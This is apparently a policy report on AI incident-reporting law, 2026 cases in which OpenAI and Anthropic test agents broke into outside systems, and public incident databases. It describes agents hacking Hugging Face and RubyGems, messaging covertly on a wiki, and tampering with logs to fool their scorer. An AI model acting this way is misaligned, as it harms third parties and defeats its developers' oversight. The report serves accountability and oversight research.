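A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out, which safeguards fell short and what its engineers knew beforehand. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. New York exempts these reports from its public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes, but the exemption mainly stops outsiders from requesting them from the state. It does not by itself stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's own copy in a lawsuit. The state office may also pass reports to the attorney general, who enforces the act and announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

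New liability laws could make it legally riskier for companies to report incidents. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes a Senate bill that would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack. If a company reported a near miss in March and the same model attacked a hospital in June, the report would be evidence that the company knew of the danger. The report could also help the company, but only if it showed a prompt and good response.

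The fines are too small to outweigh the legal risk of reporting. If a frank report makes a company one percentage point more likely to lose a $100 million lawsuit, the expected cost is $1 million, California's maximum penalty per violation. A company that considered only the money would gain nothing by reporting even if the state were certain to find out that it hadn't reported, and it would usually think discovery unlikely. Matias and Zhang accordingly warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they suggest making reports cheaper to file. Lawyers will also encourage caution. The federal guidance does not discuss legal privilege, and the National Law Review article advises companies to run incident investigations under their lawyers' direction where appropriate, to keep them confidential.

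GovAI proposes piloting a safe harbor for candid, early reports. Kolt and colleagues had earlier suggested protecting developers from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, they also proposed a kind of bond that a developer would pay on joining and recover in stages by participating in good faith.

One objection to a safe harbor is that it could let careless companies escape responsibility. Josh Hawley, one of the liability bill's sponsors, thinks a company that warns its product might escape control should still have to answer for the harm. A narrow safe harbor largely meets this objection. It could bar the use of the report itself as evidence but let courts establish the same facts from logs and testimony. A broader one could waive fines for near misses, where there is usually no victim who would lose a claim. American aviation has a similar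 rule, according to the newsletter TinyFish. It waives fines for inadvertent violations that people report within ten days, but not for accidents or deliberate violations. Companies would still have to report incidents that hurt someone or face penalties.

### Too many reports and too much detail

Businesses often object that broad definitions of an incident will bury officials in trivial reports. The worry is reasonable, because a company that can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much will report whenever it is in doubt. Suppose an office has five analysts who can each examine four reports a week, or about 1,000 a year in total. If companies file 10,000 reports, of which 50 reveal something important, analysts who choose at random will find about five of the 50. If they instead examine the tenth with the highest severity scores, and that tenth contains 90% of the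 important reports, they will find 45.

Governments can sort reports by severity, making them mandatory for serious events and voluntary for the rest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine how mandatory and voluntary reporting can work together. A common format also helps. CISA's updated form for cyber incidents uses a standard vocabulary for attackers' techniques, so analysts can connect cases that look unrelated. AI incident reporting has no equivalent yet. NIST, the NSA and CISA tell developers to score the severity of their own incidents but list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now two companies could rate the same event differently.

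Another objection is that incident reports can contain sensitive detail. An account of how an agent escaped its test environment could help someone free another agent, and a government archive of unfixed weaknesses would attract spies. The usual reply is to restrict access. New York's office must limit access to authorised staff and omit from its yearly report trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity or public safety. Moran's bill would also protect sensitive information. But spies could still target the archive, and restricting access keeps useful warnings from businesses that an agent might attack next.

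Officials could reduce both problems by collecting less information. The first report could state what happened, who might be in danger and which records the developer has preserved, but leave out the technical method. Investigators could then read the rest on the developer's premises, as auditors may have to do under the Illinois act. After fixing the weakness, the developer could publish a fuller account, since other developers would need the details to check their own systems.

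## What reporting revealed when AI agents crossed their limits in 2026

In 2026 the public learned that AI agents in training or under test at OpenAI and Anthropic had repeatedly reached systems that their developers meant to keep off limits. The only binding rules on reporting AI incidents that applied to the two companies that year were California's and the EU's, and the European Commission could not fine anyone until August. The cases therefore show how much became public when the law required little, who made it public, and how long that took.

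### From the first signs to the news

The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the agents' first unauthorised messages to one another to May 12. In late May, an internal team saw some of this activity, along with internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the agents but decided the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. On July 4 the agents caused an outage, and the people leading the response did not realise the significance of what colleagues had seen in May. Testing resumed, and by July 11 the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers.

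Hugging Face noticed the intruder, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents. It connected them to the breach on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, and reports that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

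Two other cases came to light because outsiders went looking. From May 11 to July 2, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's exchanged messages on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while searching for unauthorised agent behaviour, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reported that the researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents. Reuters first reported the episode on September 4. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks, and the company acknowledged it the next day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026).

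RubyGems distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language. Agents began flooding it with malicious packages on May 11. A member of its security team announced the attack the next day, and RubyGems paused new sign-ups. Nobody publicly tied the attack to OpenAI until September 11, when *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) did so using only the public packages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, the researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used the platform but described their tasks as benign.

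Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day Anthropic had found three incidents, the earliest from April. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. It contacted the affected organisations on July 27 but could reach only two of the three, and neither had noticed anything. It told the public on July 30. The search had missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to a later assessment by Anthropic.

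Anthropic also looked for less serious cases and disclosed several on October 9, including the visa applications and the false tip to the Philadelphia police. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) reports that the State Department dated 19 of the 20 applications to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. Police said Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told them on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*.

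| Case | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When authorities heard | When and how the public learned who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Early signs from May 12; inside the servers by July 11 | Partial signs in late May and on June 27; link made on July 20 | Law enforcement by July 16, from Hugging Face; European Commission before July 21, from OpenAI | July 21, OpenAI's announcement |
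| OpenAI agents on DseWiki | May 11 to July 2 | Some weeks before September 4 | No formal EU report, according to Euractiv | September 4, outside researchers and Reuters |
| OpenAI agents on RubyGems | From May 11 | Unknown | No formal EU report by September 18 | September 11, outside researchers |
| Anthropic models, first three incidents | From April | July 24 | European Commission before July 30 | July 30, Anthropic's announcement |
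| Anthropic model, fourth incident | January | August | Unknown | September, Anthropic's assessment |
| Anthropic model, visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September | State Department on October 8 | October 9, Anthropic's announcement, with details from the department |
| Anthropic model, police tip | July 18 | September 28 | Police on October 7 | October 9, Anthropic and the police |

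The delays follow from these dates. Where only the month of an event is known, the figures give the shortest and longest possible delay.

| Case | Event to discovery by the developer | Discovery to public disclosure | Event to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, from July 11 | 9 days | 1 day | 10 days |
| DseWiki, from May 11 | Unknown | Some weeks | 116 days |
| RubyGems, from May 11 | Unknown | Unknown | 123 days |
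| Anthropic, earliest of the first three | 85–114 days | 6 days | 91–120 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | 6–8 months | Some weeks | 7–8 months |
| Visa forms of August 2025 | About 13 months | About 2 weeks | 404–434 days |
| Police tip | 72 days | 11 days | 83 days |

Most of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed the incidents, and it published the first three within a week of finding them. In the wiki case, OpenAI already had the information but withheld it for weeks. A reporting deadline would have forced OpenAI to report sooner only if the law had counted the episode as an incident.

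Hugging Face and RubyGems both noticed the intrusions and disclosed them within days, but neither could tell whose agents were responsible. OpenAI held the records that could have identified the owner. Hugging Face found out five days after publishing a notice, while RubyGems waited four months.

The ten-day count for Hugging Face also makes OpenAI look faster, because it starts with the break-in. The public waited 24 days from the alert on June 27. If the law had required reports of near misses, as GovAI recommends, and the alert had started the clock, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by June 30, eleven days before the agents were inside Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day deadline would have required it by July 12, a day after the break-in. Even the shorter deadline would have helped only if the staff who let the evaluation continue had recognised the alert as reportable and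 an official had been ready to act on the report.

### Why California received no mandatory report

On August 10, a California legislative committee held a hearing on the Hugging Face breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The breach had caused no death, injury or catastrophe, so it could have qualified only as dangerous deception of the developer.

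The agents altered records of their own actions to deceive the program that scored them. The test measured hacking skill, so the law's exclusion for tests designed to provoke deception does not obviously apply. But the law also requires that the deception show a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does. A spokesperson for the office said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

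Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the wiki episode or the incidents at Anthropic and Meta either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. The office has no easy way to find out, because receiving no reports could mean either that no company had a reportable incident or that some company had one and did not file.

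Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. He has an interest in saying so, but the bill's yearly outside audits might have drawn attention to OpenAI's monitoring before July. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 and now want a stronger SB 53.

### How the European Commission found out

Commission officials said on July 31 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents bilaterally before making them public, according to The Indian Express. That was two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. It is not entirely clear how serious an incident must be before the AI Act requires a report.

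Commentators also disagree about whether the act covered the breach. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the Centre for European Policy, Küsters argues that it probably did not, because the act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. An internal research model drove most of the attack, which supports that view. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and DIGITAL SME, an association of small European technology companies, points out that this model is on sale in Europe and that its provider must report serious incidents. Bastians and Herbosch also concluded that the breach was reportable. If Küsters is right, OpenAI told the Commission about the most serious AI security incident so far voluntarily.

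OpenAI handled its other cases differently. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on September 18 that the AI Office knew about RubyGems and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. It also said that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach but not the wiki, and inferred that the company might be reading "serious incident" narrowly. This is hard to reconcile with a September 7 statement by the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier. According to ABC Color, he confirmed, when commenting on the wiki, that OpenAI had sent an incident report, but would not say when. He may have meant the Hugging Face report, but outsiders cannot check because the Commission does not publish these reports.

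### The limits on METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the agents' behaviour. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (beSpacific, 2026), two METR staff members and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They concentrated on July 7 to 13. Mission Local gives the full period they examined as June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the warning signs in May and the alert on July 19.

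At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how well the company had investigated and repaired them. According to Redwood Research, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other nonpublic information. OpenAI also commented on drafts, which led the investigators to change the structure, emphasis and tone in places. They did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out. They noted where they thought a redaction mattered, and said that OpenAI had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions.

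The investigation was still useful. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning, which METR called an excellent precedent. The investigators used these to count about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also corrected the usual explanation, which OpenAI (2026) had given in its first announcement, that the models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. The investigators found that the agents already had a way to produce answers and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could trick it. This finding matters for the design of future tests. OpenAI's report of August 26 gave a similar account of the agents' motives.

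So the terms allowed outsiders to check OpenAI's claims about its models, but not its claims about its own conduct. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode AI told Mission Local that what OpenAI knew and when remains an open question. The published answers come mainly from OpenAI, which admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may share confidential information with the investigators. These terms are better, but Anthropic chose them, and other companies are not required to match them.

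### How much voluntary disclosure achieved

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can point to its speed. OpenAI went public a day after it linked its agents to the breach. Anthropic started its own review two days later, urged other laboratories to do the same, and told two organisations about intrusions they had missed. The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed on August 4 that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a security test, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat. Five of the seven cases in the tables became public because the developer announced them, although neither California's law nor the EU's required a public announcement.

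The wiki is the hardest case to reconcile with this record. OpenAI said that the episode was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach, and it denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting misaligned behaviour during training and testing. That was true, but OpenAI had still announced the Hugging Face breach within a day, perhaps because Hugging Face had already publicly reported an intruder.

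The evidence on RubyGems is thinner. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) gives two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence. The company either could not find the attack in its own logs, or knew about it and chose not to contact RubyGems. The first is plausible, because Anthropic's missed transcripts show that a company can overlook an incident while searching in earnest. Either way, RubyGems lost time. The agents had tried to exploit an unreported flaw, which RubyGems fixed more than two months later, after someone discovered it independently.

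The outside researchers were searching on purpose, but they also had some luck. They could search only places that keep public records, and the agents' choice of names made the work easier. About half of the usernames on the wiki seemed to refer to OpenAI, and hundreds of the RubyGems packages had "oai" in their name or author field. Outsiders would have found little if the agents had used neutral names on a private server.

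Outsiders also cannot settle what happened. Kitts and colleagues had no access to the agents' reasoning and do not know whether the attempt to steal users' access keys succeeded. OpenAI says it could not confirm that its agents tried to exploit security flaws. An investigator with access to both sets of logs might resolve the disagreement, but no company or regulator has announced such an investigation of the RubyGems incident.

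Official questions have produced limited answers. On August 10, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar says the company's reply did not address the question. State attorneys general have more power, but they could act only after the breach became public. Alabama's has sent OpenAI a subpoena, and California's has opened an investigation.

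On this evidence, voluntary disclosure worked best when an incident was already in the news or a rival had just disclosed one. The October disclosures are the main exception, because no outsider had reported either the visa forms or the police tip. But Anthropic did not publicly name the agencies involved, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The public learned which they were because the State Department and the Philadelphia police identified themselves. The voluntary report prompted the White House task force to demand immediate disclosure the same day.

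A quick disclosure can also mislead. On July 30 Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had stated that they were in a simulation. In September, after further analysis showed that the models tended to discount evidence that the systems were real, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what they believed. A rule that required only an initial report would have left the earlier explanation on record.

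In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misaligned behaviour faster, and Anthropic said it was setting clear criteria for what it would report and when. Later that month Anthropic found the false police tip but took nine days to tell the police. The delay did no harm because a spam filter had stopped the tip before any investigator saw it.

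## Public databases of AI incidents

Neither California nor the EU publishes the individual incident reports it receives, so outsiders who want to compare cases must rely on public information. Several organisations collect this information in incident databases, where people can look for patterns across events. Sean McGregor began building one of the first, the AI Incident Database, in 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he recalls that companies were repeating one another's mistakes with AI, whereas aviation had become safe partly by studying its failures.

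### From news story to entry

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or company notice, and an editor decides whether it belongs. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: was there a specific event, can the editor identify an AI system, did the system help cause the event, was there harm or credible near harm, and is the evidence adequate? A system counts as a cause if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it.

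An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot moving dangerously qualifies if a worker cuts its power, but usually not if it detects the fault and shuts itself down. An agent that stays inside its developer's sandbox would not normally qualify under this rule, although GovAI wants developers to report some near misses of that kind.

The AI Incident Database files ten articles about one crash as ten reports under a single incident number, and it usually adds reports of a later lawsuit or recall to the same incident. Some harms are harder to divide into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody knows exactly when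 officials started using the algorithm, and the harm lasted for years as children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. A small language model discards AI stories that seem irrelevant. A larger one labels the rest as incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, or hazards, in which it plausibly could. The models then label each article separately, and the event gets the most common label. To find duplicates, the software compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the database, and a model decides whether they match. The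 monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, so later ones are likely to appear as separate events.

Software can screen far more news than human editors could, but the results are rough. On September 12, 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gained two hazard entries for what was apparently one announcement, in which the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development. Another entry combined OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face with an unrelated copyright lawsuit. Of 16 entries dated September 1 to 16, eight were classed as hazards, and four of those recorded only warnings or arguments about the future, such as a bank chief executive's remarks about job losses.

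| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Public submissions, mostly news | News from Event Registry | The AI Incident Database |
| Screening | Human editors | Language models | None of its own |
| Duplicates | Editors attach new reports to old incidents | Software groups similar summaries | Follows the AI Incident Database |
| Size in 2026 | Numbers up to 1828 by mid-November | About 17,000 incidents and hazards in mid-September | About 1,600 incidents |

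The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. It assigned 101 new incident numbers in the three months to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and 148 in the three months to July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). It added another 210 by mid-November. The website Globaia, quoting Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. But the OECD's total fell from about 17,600 to 17,000 within a few days in September, perhaps because it is reclassifying older entries.

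### One scam, three classifications

Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database is a romance scam in which a ring used voice-changing software to pose as women. On September 2, 2026, prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over the scam, which allegedly took at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people.

Four of the five questions are easy to answer here, but causation is harder because the ring might have hired women to make the calls, though probably on a smaller scale. Under the guide's rules, the entry should be dated to 2022, when the ring began creating dating profiles, not to the indictment. Editors should leave out the software's maker unless a source names it, and use the tag "voice cloning" only if the software copied a particular person's voice. The news headline used the term "voice cloning", but the editors wrote "voice-changing" in their title. They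 also wrote "allegedly", since an indictment is only an accusation.

The OECD entry lists the same scam under September 2, 2026, and classifies it as economic or property harm to the general public. It gives the software the lowest autonomy level, meaning that the software only supports people. The summary, written by a language model, omits "allegedly". The model classified the ring's reported abuse of its own workers as not directly caused by AI and excluded it from the harm attributed to AI.

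The MIT AI Incident Tracker sorts entries from the AI Incident Database by risk, cause and severity. Doing this by hand is slow. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that experts had classified 214 of more than 750 incidents by type of harm and 188 by technical cause. The tracker therefore uses a language model, as the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains. Under its scheme, the Taiwanese scam would count as fraud that people committed intentionally after the software's release. Its severity is less clear because the average loss was about $1,400, which a rater might call moderate for one victim but severe for all 20,000 together.

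Experts disagree about how to rate AI incidents. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a test in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents. The MIT team measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The reviewers' kappa was 0.31 for severity, which the team calls "fair", and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act, which it calls "moderate".

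The team then compared eight language models' labels with those the reviewers settled on after discussion. On the EU risk level, four models did worse than chance. After the team rewrote its instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' agreement with each other on all five classification schemes. This standard is easier than it sounds, because reviewers usually agree more with labels they helped to write than with another reviewer's first opinion. The team also tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents, and it plans a larger study.

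### What a rising count can mean

The number of entries in an incident database can rise because AI is causing more harm, but also because more people use AI, journalists write about it more or editors search harder for incidents. For example, if a chatbot's users increase from 100 million to 250 million in a year and journalists write about it more, its entries could increase even if it became safer.

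| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 250 million |
| Harmful events per million users | 200 | 100 |
| Harmful events | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Share that reaches the database | 1% | 1.6% |
| Entries | 200 | 400 |

A hypothetical chatbot grows from 100 million to 250 million users while the risk to each user halves, so total harm rises by a quarter. Its entries in an incident database double from 200 to 400. An analyst with usage data could calculate that entries per million users fell from 2 to 1.6, a drop of 20%, although the true rate of harm fell by 50%. The error comes entirely from a small change in under-reporting, as the share of harms missing from the database fell from 99% to 98.4%. The same entry counts would also fit a chatbot that kept 100 million users and became twice as dangerous, if the share of harms reported stayed constant.

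Press attention and editors' interests and effort vary, and they affect which incidents get recorded. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says that the rise in incidents partly reflects closer media scrutiny and that journalists cover only some of the harm people experience. After reading about manipulated videos around Kosovo's election, Atherton searched back through the local press, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern that small country. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

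Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and reporting in English, and to miss harm inside private organisations. They caution that a country or industry with no entries may still have had incidents.

The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, a measure that partly corrects for growing coverage. But the share also depends on what else journalists write about, so a wave of stories about AI company profits would lower it even if incidents were just as frequent. Shares within a database can mislead in a similar way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents due to AI's lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share involving fraud and manipulation rose. If capability and robustness failures rose from 50 of 100 entries to 80 of 400, their share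 would still fall from 50% to 20%.

### Reports from companies, users and victims

The company that runs a system often knows far more about a failure than a journalist does. The AI Incident Database began tagging responses from developers and deployers so that their disclosures could fill gaps in news coverage. *From Incidents to Insights*, a 2025 analysis of 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, found very few official responses.

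McGregor attributes this mainly to fear of lawsuits, which also gives companies a reason not to report to governments. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, when about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. That could make products safer, but the public could not study the incidents. McGregor advises governments to begin with AI security incidents, where they have experience and face less political resistance. A system for security incidents would suit break-ins by AI agents better than cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm.

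Some organisations publish their own accounts of incidents. Of the five newest entries on the AI Incident Database's front page in mid-November 2026, four were based on a notice from an organisation involved in the case, and the fifth, on the Taiwanese scam, was based on a news story. A Japanese city announced that its autonomous bus had hit a wall, and a New York medical school disclosed unauthorised use of patients' data. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported that agents in another company's safety test had tried to exploit Epoch's website. Epoch left out the models' names because it had not verified them.

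Individual users and victims have a harder time reporting incidents. Anyone can submit a case, but the editors need a public source. They use a firsthand social media post only if nothing better exists and they can preserve or corroborate it. Many victims also can't tell which system harmed them. According to Booth, more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer, partly because reports about scams on Facebook or Instagram rarely identify the tools the scammers used. The databases have few resources to investigate. In 2024 CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* compared five databases and found that they relied mainly on citizen reports, volunteer data entry and irregular donations.

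### Agents that no frontier developer watches

Open-weight models make missing information harder to recover. This is one reason Matias and Zhang, in their October 2026 memo on New York's RAISE Act, want reports from both the model's developer and the other companies that deploy an agent. Suppose a small software firm builds an agent for paying invoices on an open-weight model, and the agent sends a customer's money to a fraudster. The model's developer sees nothing. The software firm may have logs, the customer sees that money is missing, and the bank knows where it went. These three each hold part of the information needed for an incident entry, and a newspaper is unlikely to cover one misdirected payment.

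Matias and Zhang also argue that disclosure will be unreliable without standards for reporting and analysing incidents. They want strong rules for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest, since a company that analyses its own agent's failure has reason to blame the customer.

The OECD has drafted a standard for reporting AI incidents. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's portal for product recalls. They kept the criteria that appeared in at least three sources, added others that supplied essential detail, and ended with 29. Seven are mandatory, including a description of the incident, the type of harm, its severity, and the connection between the AI system and the incident, according to the OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*.

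Perset and colleagues favour agreeing on a format now because aligning national systems later would be costly. But a common format does not guarantee comparable answers, since reviewers can disagree, as MIT's did about severity. The framework also gives no guidance on corrective action and leaves detailed questions about causes to further guidelines, so it is of little help for the analysis Matias and Zhang want. The OECD is still developing a way for the public to submit incidents in this format.

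### What the entries can support

One well-documented entry can prove that a type of incident is possible. In March 2026, a Waymo robotaxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A city can ask Waymo how emergency crews can move a stopped car before it knows how often such obstructions happen.

Collecting incidents also helps people see categories. Atherton grouped 19 of the incidents added from May to July 2026 as failures in legal, journalistic and other formal records, many of them court filings with invented citations. A judge who saw only one such filing might have blamed a careless lawyer. *From Incidents to Insights* uses the news reports to study how companies, officials and others respond after harm, which journalists often cover in more detail than technical causes.

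Databases can suggest hypotheses for other methods to test. Reports of harmful interactions with chatbots, including delusions, rose in 2025, according to Booth. To find out whether chatbots cause delusions, researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar non-users. Drug regulators also receive reports without knowing how many people took each drug, and they use statistical methods to find drug and symptom pairs that are reported unexpectedly often. Simon Mylius, who works on the MIT tracker, is helping to adapt techniques from disease surveillance to AI incidents.

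## How drug, aviation and vehicle safety systems learn from reports

Drug regulators have long faced two problems that AI incident databases also face. They often don't know how many people use a product, and most harms are never reported to them. Even so, they sometimes detect a danger within weeks. Aviation and road safety agencies collect reports differently, and comparing the three systems helps show when reporting works.

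### Signals from drug reports

Doctors, pharmacists, patients and manufacturers can file a spontaneous report when they suspect that a medicine harmed someone, without having to prove it. For example, US health officials encourage people to use the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System to report any significant illness after a COVID-19 vaccination, whether or not the vaccine clearly caused it.

Many of these illnesses are coincidences, so analysts look for reactions that appear unusually often with one product. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

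PRR = [*a*/(*a*+*b*)] / [*c*/(*c*+*d*)]

Suppose a database holds 200 reports on one product and 10,000 on all the others.

| | Reports that name the reaction | Reports that name something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product | *a* = 20 | *b* = 180 | 200 |
| All other products | *c* = 100 | *d* = 9,900 | 10,000 |

The reaction appears in 10% of the drug's reports and 1% of all other reports, so the ratio is 10. Analysts call this a signal, meaning that someone should investigate. It does not yet show that the drug causes the reaction, because patients may be taking it for a disease that produces the same symptom.

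The ratio can be misleadingly high or low. If a newspaper story prompts 20 more reports of the reaction, the ratio rises to about 18, although the drug is no more dangerous. If patients send in 800 reports of a harmless rash, the reaction's share falls to 2% and the ratio to 2, so analysts might overlook a real problem. Small numbers are another risk, since one report out of ten would also give a ratio of 10.

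Missing reports do less damage if they go missing evenly. If only half of the reports in the table had arrived, the comparison would be 10 of 100 against 50 of 5,000, and the ratio would still be 10. In practice, most reports do go missing. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had been reported. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. To estimate the true number of reactions, a regulator would have to multiply the reports by about 17 at the median rate, but by about 6 at 82% and 50 at 98%.

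Doctors do not reliably report even serious drug reactions. In general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for serious ones, while in hospitals it was 95% for serious ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national reporting programme. An Australian hospital reported 72% of its 81 patients with severe skin reactions. Training may explain some of the difference. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated an earlier review that had strongly linked under-reporting to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes.

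### Six cases in 6.8 million doses

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine on February 27, 2021. On April 13, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended pausing its use after six recipients developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by April 12, according to *A Review on Current COVID-19 Vaccines*.

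A clinical trial could not reliably have found a reaction this rare. *Updated Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (MacNeil, Su and colleagues, 2021) gives a reporting rate of 7 cases per million doses among women aged 18 to 49. At that rate, a trial that gave the vaccine to 20,000 such women would produce 0.14 cases on average. The company's main trial did record one case, in a man, but a single case is hard to interpret.

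Several things made the signal easy to see after release. Brain clots with low platelets are so unusual that six cases stood out, and European doctors had just described similar cases after AstraZeneca's vaccine. Symptoms began 6 to 15 days after a single injection. Officials also knew how many doses people had received and had no reports of the syndrome after either of the other two vaccines in use.

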